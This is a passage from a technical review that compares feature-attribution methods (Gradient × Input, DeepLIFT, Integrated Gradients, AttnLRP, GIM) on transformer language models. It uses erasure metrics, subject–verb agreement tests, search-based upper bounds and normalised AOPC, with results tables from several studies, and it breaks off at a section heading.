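The temperature also matters least. On film reviews with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, GIM's comprehensiveness is 0.83. It falls to 0.82 without the temperature, 0.61 without the fixed normalisation and 0.37 without the halving. GIM without its temperature is nearly AttnLRP, and the main remaining difference is the rule for activation functions. Most of GIM's gain over Gradient × Input was therefore already available in 2024. Fixing the normalisation doesn't always help. On the three-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, leaving it out raised comprehensiveness on five of six datasets, though it worsened sufficiency on five.

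### Which metric prefers which rule

CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ mainly in whether credit passes through the softmax, so comparing them shows what that step contributes. You et al., who designed neither method, made this comparison on BERT models fine-tuned for SST and IMDB. They correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and recorded the model's output. They summarized the results by the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better.

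| Dataset | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST | IG | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
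| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | IG | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

You et al. say that CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP does better on the removal tests. Their table supports this only partly, and only on SST, where CP-LRP still does better when the least relevant tokens are removed first. On IMDB, CP-LRP is slightly ahead on every measure.

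Ranking words by leave-one-out does not always give the best removal curves, though it should if leave-one-out were the truth about which words matter. On SST, AttnLRP does better than leave-one-out when the most relevant tokens are removed first (0.05 against 0.33), and on IMDB both redesigned methods have about twice the gap of leave-one-out. The two measures can disagree because leave-one-out removes one word at a time, while a removal curve removes many together. CP-LRP is the better choice on the SST evidence for judging whether a single word was decisive, and AttnLRP is better for finding a short list of words to delete.

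Replacing AttnLRP's rule with CP-LRP's one layer at a time raised the correlation with leave-one-out most in the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to its softmax rule, which relies on a local slope and so misses the large change caused by removing a token. Their tables don't include Gradient × Input or DeepLIFT.

### Subject–verb agreement

A test with a known answer avoids the choice between removal metrics. Arras and colleagues used sentences such as "The officers that love the skater smile", where the verb has to agree with "officers". They had each model choose between the singular and plural verb, used each method to explain the difference between the two logits, and checked whether the subject scored highly. The test used about 29,000 samples of real text, with subjects marked by a parser, and counted only those the model predicted correctly.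 The table shows how often a subject token was among the two highest-scored tokens.

| Model | Random | Gradient × Input | Gradient norm | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.080 | 0.292 | 0.775 | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT-large | 0.080 | 0.212 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.592 | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.277 | 0.321 | 0.579 | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.365 | 0.283 | 0.690 | 0.884 |
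| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.241 | 0.377 | 0.275 | 0.747 | 0.885 |

Gradient × Input, with a signed sum, does about as well as guessing on GPT-2 and not much better on Llama. On BERT it beats guessing but trails the gradient norm by a wide margin, as it did with planted tokens in the study by Bastings and colleagues. The gradient norm ties with AttnLRP on BERT-base, but on Llama it is barely better than guessing and worse than Gradient × Input. So the advice to use a norm, which the BERT evidence supports fairly well, does not carry over to Llama on this task. I don't know of a good explanation, and Arras and colleagues can't explain the differences between model families either.

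Two of the paper's authors had also worked on AttnLRP, but ALTI-Logit, a method from another group, did best on both GPT-2 models, with scores of 0.867 and 0.885. ALTI-Logit follows each token's contribution through the attention layers with the attention weights held fixed.

Treating the subject as the correct answer assumes that the model relies on it, but the model could in principle use another word to tell whether the verb should be singular or plural. Mislabeling the subject can also change the scores a lot. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in the sentence as the answer, even when the verb belonged to a different one. According to Arras and colleagues, this lowered ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one over the subject's rank) on GPT-2 small to about 0.60, compared with the 0.81 they found.

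DeepLIFT is missing from this test too.

### Erasure on seven language models

Edin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that includes both simple methods, using seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, fact checking and question answering. The results for film reviews below give comprehensiveness first (higher is better) and sufficiency second (lower is better).

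| Model | Gradient × Input | DeepLIFT | IG | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.17 | – | 0.60 / 0.11 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.04 / 0.52 | 0.22 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.13 | – | 0.44 / 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.34 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.28 / 0.49 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.71 / 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.78 / 0.30 |
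| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.71 / 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.42 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.00 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.19 | 0.83 / 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.35 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.76 / 0.31 |

(Some sufficiency scores elsewhere in the paper exceed 1, so they can't be the plain probability differences of the BERT benchmarks, and the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.)

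GIM comes from the same paper as these results, and its temperature was chosen using results on two of the six test datasets. AttnLRP comes from earlier work, so its scores are better evidence. Across the five models with AttnLRP scores, Gradient × Input beats AttnLRP in 3 of 60 comparisons and DeepLIFT beats it in 1. All four wins are on the three-billion-parameter Qwen. On tweet sentiment with that model, DeepLIFT has the best comprehensiveness of any method, at 0.75, followed by Gradient × Input at 0.73, GIM at 0.72 and AttnLRP at 0.66.

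The comparison with IG is much closer, with Gradient × Input scoring higher on comprehensiveness in 13 of 42 cases. Six of these are on the smaller Qwen, where IG scores 0.03 or less on five datasets. IG's near-zero scores on one model and good scores on another suggest a problem with the reference input or the number of steps, though the results alone can't show which. DeepLIFT beats Gradient × Input on comprehensiveness in 26 of 42 cases, so the ranking that Sanyal and Ren found on BERT-type models does not hold here.

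Model size has no clear effect on the simple methods. On film reviews, Gradient × Input has the same comprehensiveness on the 1B and 8B Llama models, but its sufficiency is worse on the 8B model. It does better on both measures on the 3B model.

### Removing equal amounts of text

Huang and Chan (2026) report more favorable results in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They start from a flaw in soft erasure metrics, which use a word's score as the probability of keeping (or removing) its embedding. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and so looks better on sufficiency. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, compared with 19 for Gradient × Input, and so had the better soft sufficiency (0.132 against 0.086).

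Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 keep half the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.04, which keep 34%. With the correction, every method keeps the same share of words on average. Huang and Chan average the results over targets from 5% to 95%. Higher is better on both of their metrics.

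They also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. It multiplies the gradient at an attention layer's output by each token's value vector and attention weight. This is Gradient × Input on the value vectors with attention held fixed. Grad-ELLM then replaces the softmax weights with flatter ones and drops negative scores. The averages below cover two sentiment datasets, one question-answering dataset and two text generation tasks.

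| Method | Sufficiency: Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness: Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.370 |
| IG | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
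| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |

On sufficiency, Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT do as well as any other method on the smaller models, and slightly better than Grad-ELLM, the method the paper proposes. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM comes first on all three models. Its lead on the smaller Llama depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where scores are above 2, while scores on the other datasets stay below 1. Without BoolQ, the averages are 0.550 for Grad-ELLM, 0.549 for Gradient × Input and 0.552 for DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also set the number of layers in Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, picking whichever number scored best.

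I would not read the table as a success for the simple methods, because random scores are too close to theirs. Random scores beat both Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT on comprehensiveness with all three models on SST-2 and with both Llama models on IMDb. A metric is weak evidence about which method is best when most methods have trouble beating random scores on it. The comparison includes neither AttnLRP nor GIM.

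The DeepLIFT results may not be independent of the Gradient × Input results. On Mistral, the two methods' scores differ by at most 0.002 on both metrics for four of the five datasets. Huang and Chan computed the comparison methods with Inseq, a toolkit that builds on Captum, so the scores are probably this close because the software used ordinary gradients for almost everything. WikiBio is an odd exception, with comprehensiveness scores of 0.600 for DeepLIFT and 0.482 for Gradient × Input.

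When a model generates text rather than a short label, a common way to explain the whole answer is to score the prompt separately for each generated token and add up the scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* argues that this leaves out any influence that reaches the answer through earlier generated tokens. For example, if the final answer depends on an intermediate result the model wrote, the part of the prompt that led to that result gets too little credit. The paper's method also counts this indirect influence, and the paper reports an average gain in faithfulness of up to 40% for the attribution methods it was applied to. Any weakness of Gradient × Input on long answers may therefore come partly from the way researchers add up its scores.

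### What a new method has to beat

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (March 2026), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues report that Gradient × Input gets its worst result on sentiment. They tested Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the embeddings of selected tokens with zeros and measuring the probability of the correct next token. Their total score, where higher is better, is the probability that remains when only the top tokens are kept, minus what remains when those tokens are zeroed.

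| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient × Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

On IMDb and factual completion, Gradient × Input scores practically the same as random. It does better than random on reading comprehension, where the answer sits in one short span, but still gets less than half of IG's score. Jantsch and colleagues also measured how far each method's scores were from adding up to the logit, relative to the logit's size. The error for Gradient × Input was 1.01, about the same as if its scores had summed to zero. Their own method's error was 0.73, which is better but still far from zero.

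The proposed method starts from the output direction of the target token and carries it backwards through the network. It holds the normalisation fixed, uses the ratio of output to input at activation functions, and takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. By default, it assigns half the credit in an attention layer to the value and a quarter each to the query and the key, the same shares as in AttnLRP. The two methods must therefore be very close, but the main table includes neither AttnLRP nor DeepLIFT. The new method's 28-point lead over Gradient × Input on IMDb is good evidence for this family of rules, but almost no evidence of how the method compares with others in the family.

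Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT have become weak comparisons for generative models, both on erasure tests and on tests with known answers. They lose even to methods that the researchers running the tests didn't develop. AttnLRP beats both by wide margins in Edin and colleagues' tables, and ALTI-Logit beats Gradient × Input in those of Arras and colleagues. Compute is no longer a good reason to leave out the stronger methods. Gradient × Input is still worth running as a control, because AttnLRP and GIM are the same calculation with a few derivatives changed, and the unmodified version is needed to measure how much those changes contribute. A win over Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT and IG is weak evidence for a new one-pass method unless the paper also compares it with AttnLRP and random scores.

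## Why simple gradients can match costlier methods

Gradient × Input loses most comparisons on transformers, but it matched Integrated Gradients (IG) on handwritten digits and on a shallow sentiment network, and on BERT it has a small lead in log-odds on two datasets. Most of the likely causes lie in the model or the metric, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of the attribution scores. Two methods can also tie while both fall far short of the best possible benchmark score, as researchers found when they searched directly for the words that would achieve it.

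### Is the model nearly linear?

Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT, IG and leave-one-out all agree on a linear model. Proposition 4 of Ancona and colleagues shows that these methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. According to the proof, a nonlinear model must have two features whose joint removal changes the output by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately.

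The proof leaves out models that are nonlinear but additive, meaning each feature has its own curve and features do not interact. For example, in f = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.96, setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 0.46, and setting both to zero lowers it by exactly the sum of the two. Leave-one-out, IG and DeepLIFT all give 0.96 and 0.46, but Gradient × Input gives 0.14 and 0.39, which ranks the features in the wrong order. The other three methods are accurate as long as features do not interact, while Gradient × Input is accurate only if each feature's effect is also close to a straight line.

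The shallow IMDB network was as accurate as the LSTM, so adding up word contributions is apparently enough to classify most film reviews. The evidence suggests that a fine-tuned transformer does not learn a similar rule. On BERT, You and colleagues found a correlation of about zero between IG and leave-one-out, whereas a linear model would give a correlation near 1.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, provide a broader comparison on RoBERTa. They masked random tokens in half of each training batch to get the model used to masked text. To test a method, they masked the top-scored 10% of tokens, recomputed the scores, masked another 10%, and so on. The method's score is the area between the performance curve for random masking and the curve for the method, as a percentage. A negative score means the method did worse than random masking. The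 datasets include MNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, and bAbI-2, a synthetic question-answering dataset.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, signed | −3.7 | 0.6 | 19.7 |
| Gradient × Input, absolute | 7.1 | 5.7 | 27.3 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 8.8 | 28.5 |
| IG, signed | 31.8 | 18.5 | 40.3 |
| IG, absolute | 13.7 | 9.1 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 34.7 | 40.2 |
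| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 11.8 | 28.5 |

If RoBERTa were nearly linear in its word embeddings, the three signed methods would score about the same, but on SST-2 their scores range from −3.7 to 51.6. Some of that gap may come from the choice of reference, since leave-one-out and the test both use the mask token while the other two methods measure from zero, but the gap is still hard to reconcile with near-linearity.

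Madsen and colleagues were surprised that Gradient × Input did worst. A plausible cause is that layer normalisation makes the signs of the attribution scores unreliable. This fits the improvement from −3.7 to 7.1 when they ignored the sign.

### Removing one word and removing several

A first-order estimate suits a test that removes one word, but becomes less reliable as the test removes more. Suppose a test sets the vectors of a set S of words to zero. Write sᵢ for word i's Gradient × Input score and H for the matrix of second derivatives at the input. With all sums over the words in S, the fall in output is

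D(S) = Σᵢ sᵢ − ½ Σᵢ cᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢⱼ + higher-order terms

where cᵢ = xᵢᵀHᵢᵢxᵢ is the curvature of a single word's effect and cᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀHᵢⱼxⱼ is the interaction between two words. Gradient × Input predicts only the first sum.

If the higher-order terms are zero, we can also work out the other methods' errors. Leave-one-out gives word i a score of sᵢ − ½cᵢ, which accounts for curvature and misses only the interactions. IG from zero also subtracts half of each interaction involving the word. The sum of its scores over S therefore handles interactions between removed words correctly, but wrongly subtracts half of each interaction between a removed word and a word that stays.

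The table shows the counts of these errors for a test that removes 5 of 25 words, assuming every curvature and interaction term has the same size and sign.

| Method | Source of error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 5 half-curvatures and 10 interactions | 12.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 10 interactions | 10 |
| IG from zero | 100 half-interactions with remaining words | 50 |

Under these assumptions, a method with one backward pass predicts the effect of the removal better than IG. IG predicts it better than leave-one-out only when the test removes more than 13 of the 25 words. Real interactions differ in size and sign, so many would cancel and IG's disadvantage would be smaller. The expansion also describes BERT's embedding layer poorly, because normalisation makes the higher-order terms large there. Still, it shows that IG spends part of its extra computation on interactions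 that removing a few words doesn't test.

Ancona and colleagues saw a crossover of this kind on a digit classifier with sigmoid units. Removing the pixels that leave-one-out ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but IG's ranking did better after about 20 of the image's 784 pixels, far fewer than half. They suggest that neighbouring white pixels matter little individually but a lot together, which would make the interactions among top-ranked pixels unusually strong.

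An error in the predicted fall affects an erasure metric only if it changes which words the test removes. The review "never dull and quite charming" can again serve as an example, with invented effects on the logit. Removing "never" lowers the logit by 2.0, because "dull" then stands alone. Removing "dull" lowers it by 0.7, and removing "charming" lowers it by 0.6. If a test removes two words, leave-one-out picks "never" and "dull". But removing both lowers the logit by only 0.8, so their interaction is 2.0 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 1.9. Removing "never" and "charming" lowers it by 2.6, if those two don't interact. Leave-one-out picks the wrong second word because the interaction of 1.9 is larger than the 0.1 lead "dull" had over "charming". If the lead had been more than 1.9, "dull" would have been the right choice despite the interaction.

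### Scoring that hides differences

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words are in the top set, so two methods that score words quite differently can tie. Suppose that removing one strong sentiment word lowers the probability by 0.30, and that removing each of the next four words lowers it by another 0.01. A perfect method would reach 0.34, but a method that found the strong word and picked the other four at random would still get about 0.30. This fits Sanyal and Ren's finding that IG and their Discretized IG were about equally good at finding the top 5% of words and differed only as the test removed more.

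However, coarse scoring cannot explain Gradient × Input's large losses, such as its loss to IG on SST-2 in Enguehard's rerun with BERT. If one strong word usually decides the prediction, Gradient × Input must often have missed that word.

Ignoring the sign of the scores has a larger effect in the table from Madsen and colleagues. On SST-2, it lowers leave-one-out from 51.6 to 16.6 and IG from 31.8 to 13.7, close to the 12.2 of the plain gradient's norm. On bAbI-2, all the unsigned methods are within two points of each other. Unsigned scores rank words that count against the prediction near the top, and masking those words makes the model more confident. The methods tie because those that need more compute lose an advantage. This may also be why Atanasova and colleagues found all the gradient methods within a point of each other on e-SNLI when they used the L2 norm.

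### Errors that costlier methods add

Gradient × Input takes its gradient at the real text, so it avoids the artificial points on IG's path that Sanyal and Ren blame for IG's errors. Enguehard's results suggest that the choice of reference matters more than these points. Sequential IG usually beat IG even though it also uses such points, and IG beat Discretized IG when both used the mask token as the reference.

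A poor reference can cancel the benefit of Integrated Gradients' extra passes, though Gradient × Input's fixed zero reference may also be a poor choice.

### Why the winner depends on the test

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model g, usually linear, that imitates the real model f around an input x₀. The best explanation is

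g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

where ξ is a random disturbance of the input and ℓ measures how much f and g disagree on the disturbed input. Han and colleagues prove that eight common methods solve this problem for different choices of ξ and ℓ. Five of them are in the table.

| Method | Inputs on which g imitates f | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x₀ plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
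| Gradient × Input | x₀ multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradients |
| IG from zero | x₀ multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | x₀ with random sets of features at zero | Outputs |

DeepLIFT does not fit this framework.

Their "no free lunch" theorem defines the distance d between f and the class of simple models as the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any g in the class can achieve. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst loss is at least d. The proof constructs this second neighbourhood to include an input where the explanation fails. The theorem assumes that ℓ is zero only when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. If f and g are both linear, d is zero and the bound is trivial.

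The bad neighbourhood can be anywhere, including among inputs that no one would test, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that does best on every word-deletion test. Han and colleagues' experiments are more informative about benchmarks. They tested explanation methods on small neural networks trained on two tables of numbers, one for predicting life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and the other for predicting whether borrowers would repay on time. When the test replaced features with zero, Gradient × Input was among the best methods, along with IG, LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out. When the test added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best.

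So when the network is simple and the test removes features, Gradient × Input can match methods that need hundreds of passes. This does not carry over to RoBERTa. In Madsen and colleagues' results, the plain gradient's norm beats both versions of Gradient × Input on all three datasets shown above, even though masking a token is closer to zeroing a feature than to adding noise.

Han and colleagues recommend the plain gradient over the standard Gradient × Input for continuous data because the gradient recovers the weights of a linear model. This recommendation follows from their criterion and does not apply to questions about removing features.

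### What the impossibility results cover

A plain gradient can also be more reliable than IG for some questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a feature's score reveals about the model's behaviour when that feature moves within a small distance δ of its current value. The paper considers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity, as the paper defines it, means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, satisfy both properties.

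Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the reference of 0 and 1 at the input of 2. Completeness requires a score of 1 whether the output is rising, flat or falling at 2, but the gradient there is positive, zero or negative respectively.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to many features. They prove that no rule based only on the scores of such a method can be guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling two local behaviours apart. The result rests on two assumptions:

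- The feature can take values on both sides of the small interval around its current value, and the reference distribution gives some weight to values outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to connect any local behaviour to the rest of the function with many straight pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so the theorem does not show that IG fails on a particular trained BERT. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. DeepLIFT falls outside their definition because its scores depend on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it.

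The theorem is about small changes to the input, whereas an erasure metric makes a large change. In the one-feature example, IG's score of 1 equals the drop in output when we replace the input with the reference. The theorem therefore explains how a gradient can beat IG at finding which way to adjust a feature, but not why the two would tie on comprehensiveness.

Later papers reach related conclusions under other assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature its own score can fail even on very simple functions that contain a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Scoring "never dull" as a unit would avoid the error in the example above. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a local explanation reveals something about the decision function only if we assume the function is simple or robust.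 Near-linearity would be one such assumption.

### How much room is left

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing a concrete question and answering it by running the model many times. For an erasure metric, this means searching for the words that give the best score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), by Zhou and Shah, does this with beam search, which removes one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial sequences. Even when it kept only one sequence, the search beat LIME, the best attribution method they tried, and ran more than ten times faster.

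Ranking all the words of a 25-word text this way takes at most 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 forward passes. The number grows with the square of the length, so a 240-token review would need almost 29,000.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, limited each method to about 1,000 passes per explanation. Their Parallel Local Search works as follows:

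1. Start ten runs, each with a random set of words to keep.
2. In each run, swap a kept word for a removed one, and continue swapping until the set is one that no run has tried.
3. Compute the metric for the new set, and adopt the set only if it scores better.
4. Stop after 100 forward passes per run and return the best set.

They trained ten BERT models per dataset and explained 500 texts from each. The table gives comprehensiveness, averaged over removals of 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens. Random search tries random sets and returns the best one.

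| Dataset | IG | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| BoolQ | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| FEVER | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| MultiRC | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

IG reached only 23 to 47% of the comprehensiveness that Parallel Local Search achieved. When Hase and colleagues repeated the test on models trained on texts with hidden words, to make such texts less unusual for the models, IG reached 26 to 57%.

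None of these five tasks is sentiment classification. The SST-2 experiment used the 500 shortest test sentences, which average about 11 tokens, so that every possible set could be checked.

| Method on short SST-2 sentences | Comprehensiveness | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.563 | 100% |
| Parallel Local Search | 0.563 | 100% |
| Random search | 0.561 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.524 | 93% |
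| Taylor Search | 0.457 | 81% |
| Plain gradient, signed sum | 0.026 | 5% |

Random search does so well because these sentences have few token subsets to search. An eleven-token sentence has at most 462 subsets of any one size, so 1,000 random tries usually include one of the best.

The plain gradient's 5% is not a fair measure of simple gradients because Hase and colleagues summed the gradient over the embedding dimensions, which on BERT leaves only rounding error. Taylor Search is a better test of first-order estimates. It predicts which swap will help most from the gradient with respect to the attention mask, which controls whether the model can attend to each token. It reached 81% of the maximum, but it could use up to 1,000 passes, so a single gradient would probably do worse.

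LIME fits a linear model to BERT's outputs on texts with words hidden. Its 93% is the best support for a weaker form of the near-linearity argument. The score suggests that adding up word effects describes BERT fairly well on short sentiment sentences, even though BERT is not linear in its embeddings. On the longer BoolQ passages, LIME reaches 71% of what Parallel Local Search finds.

An attribution method can't avoid part of these gaps, because it has to use one ranking throughout, while the search can choose a new set of words for each metric and each number of words. The beam search in Madsen and colleagues' experiments also produces a single ranking, so it is a fairer standard. On SST-2 it scores 56.4. Leave-one-out, recomputed at each step, reaches 91% of that score, signed IG reaches 56%, and the plain gradient's norm, the best one-pass method in their comparison, reaches 22%. Signed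 Gradient × Input is worse than random. On RoBERTa-large the order is the same, with scores of 55.6 for beam search, 49.4 for leave-one-out, 40.1 for signed IG and −3.4 for signed Gradient × Input.

A simple gradient can therefore be hard to beat among one-pass methods and still be far from the best possible score. The gap depends on the task and the method. On bAbI-2, for example, signed IG scores 40.3, close to beam search's 41.1. On BoolQ, leave-one-out scores 26.3 and beam search 21.2, so beam search is not a strict upper limit.

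A method can score higher without explaining the model better. De Cao and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a model that decides whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient set of digits would return a single 8, although the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the metric is then at fault, and that a better definition of "used by the model" would give the search a better target.

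## What can and cannot be compared across fine-tuned sentiment models

On SST-2, Sanyal and Ren report a comprehensiveness of 0.112 for Gradient × Input on DistilBERT and 0.168 on BERT. This doesn't show that the method is more faithful on BERT, because some models' probabilities fall more easily than others' when words are removed, however good the attribution scores are. The order was also reversed in Enguehard's rerun, which apparently used the same two models and gave 0.112 on DistilBERT and 0.092 on BERT.

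### Each model has its own range

Even perfect attribution scores get different results on different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models of four features, each of which equals 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and Gradient × Input gives the exact contributions for both. The test removes all the features one at a time, highest score first, and averages the total fall in output after each removal. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For f₁ the falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For f₂ they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. f₂ gets the better score only because it relies mostly on one feature.

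Interactions between features can give two models AOPC ranges that don't overlap. Edin and colleagues also built a model whose features work in pairs, where either member of a pair is enough, as "charming" or "delightful" might be in a review. Its AOPC can only lie between 0.325 and 0.6. In a second model, where both members of a pair are necessary, the range is 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst feature ranking on the second model scores higher than the best ranking on the first.

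Their remedy is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach on the same model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

(The printed formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. The paper's algorithm has it right.)

Suppose an attribution method makes the same mistake on both linear models and swaps the two most important features.

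| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible AOPC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Lowest possible AOPC | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| AOPC with the top two features swapped | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| Normalised AOPC | 0.90 | 0.77 |

f₂ does better on the raw scores and f₁ does better on the normalised ones. That makes sense because the swap matters more on f₂, where the top feature contributes 0.7 and the next one only 0.2.

For short texts, Edin and colleagues found the upper and lower limits of the score by trying every order of removing the words. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa fine-tuned on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT fine-tuned on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible on the first model but poor on the second. For longer texts they used beam search, which takes about B × N² forward passes for N words and a beam of B partial orders. With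 a beam of 5, a text of 100 words took around a minute on an A100 graphics card, and one of 512 tokens took ten minutes. For models trained on AG-News, a set of news articles, the limits did not stabilize until the beam reached 1,000.

They then compared rankings before and after normalisation, using 12 public models and eight attribution methods, including Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same. Sufficiency here means the AOPC when the lowest-scored words are perturbed first.

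| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Edin and colleagues conclude that normalisation changes the ranking of models but mostly preserves the ranking of methods within a model. On the sentiment datasets, this is clear for sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, the ranking of models changes only a little, and on SST-2 it changes no more than the ranking of methods does. The ranking of methods can change because each text has its own score limits, so normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Since that ranking mostly holds, comparing Gradient × Input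 with DeepLIFT on one BERT checkpoint is fairly safe without normalisation.

Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On Yelp, DecompX, the best method in the study, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT fine-tuned on IMDB and 0.44 on a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same data. So it came much closer to the best ranking on BERT than on RoBERTa. But both limits used for normalisation come from the model's outputs on masked text, and normalisation can't correct for a model that behaves erratically on such text.

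### Confidence, and what a model does with almost no text

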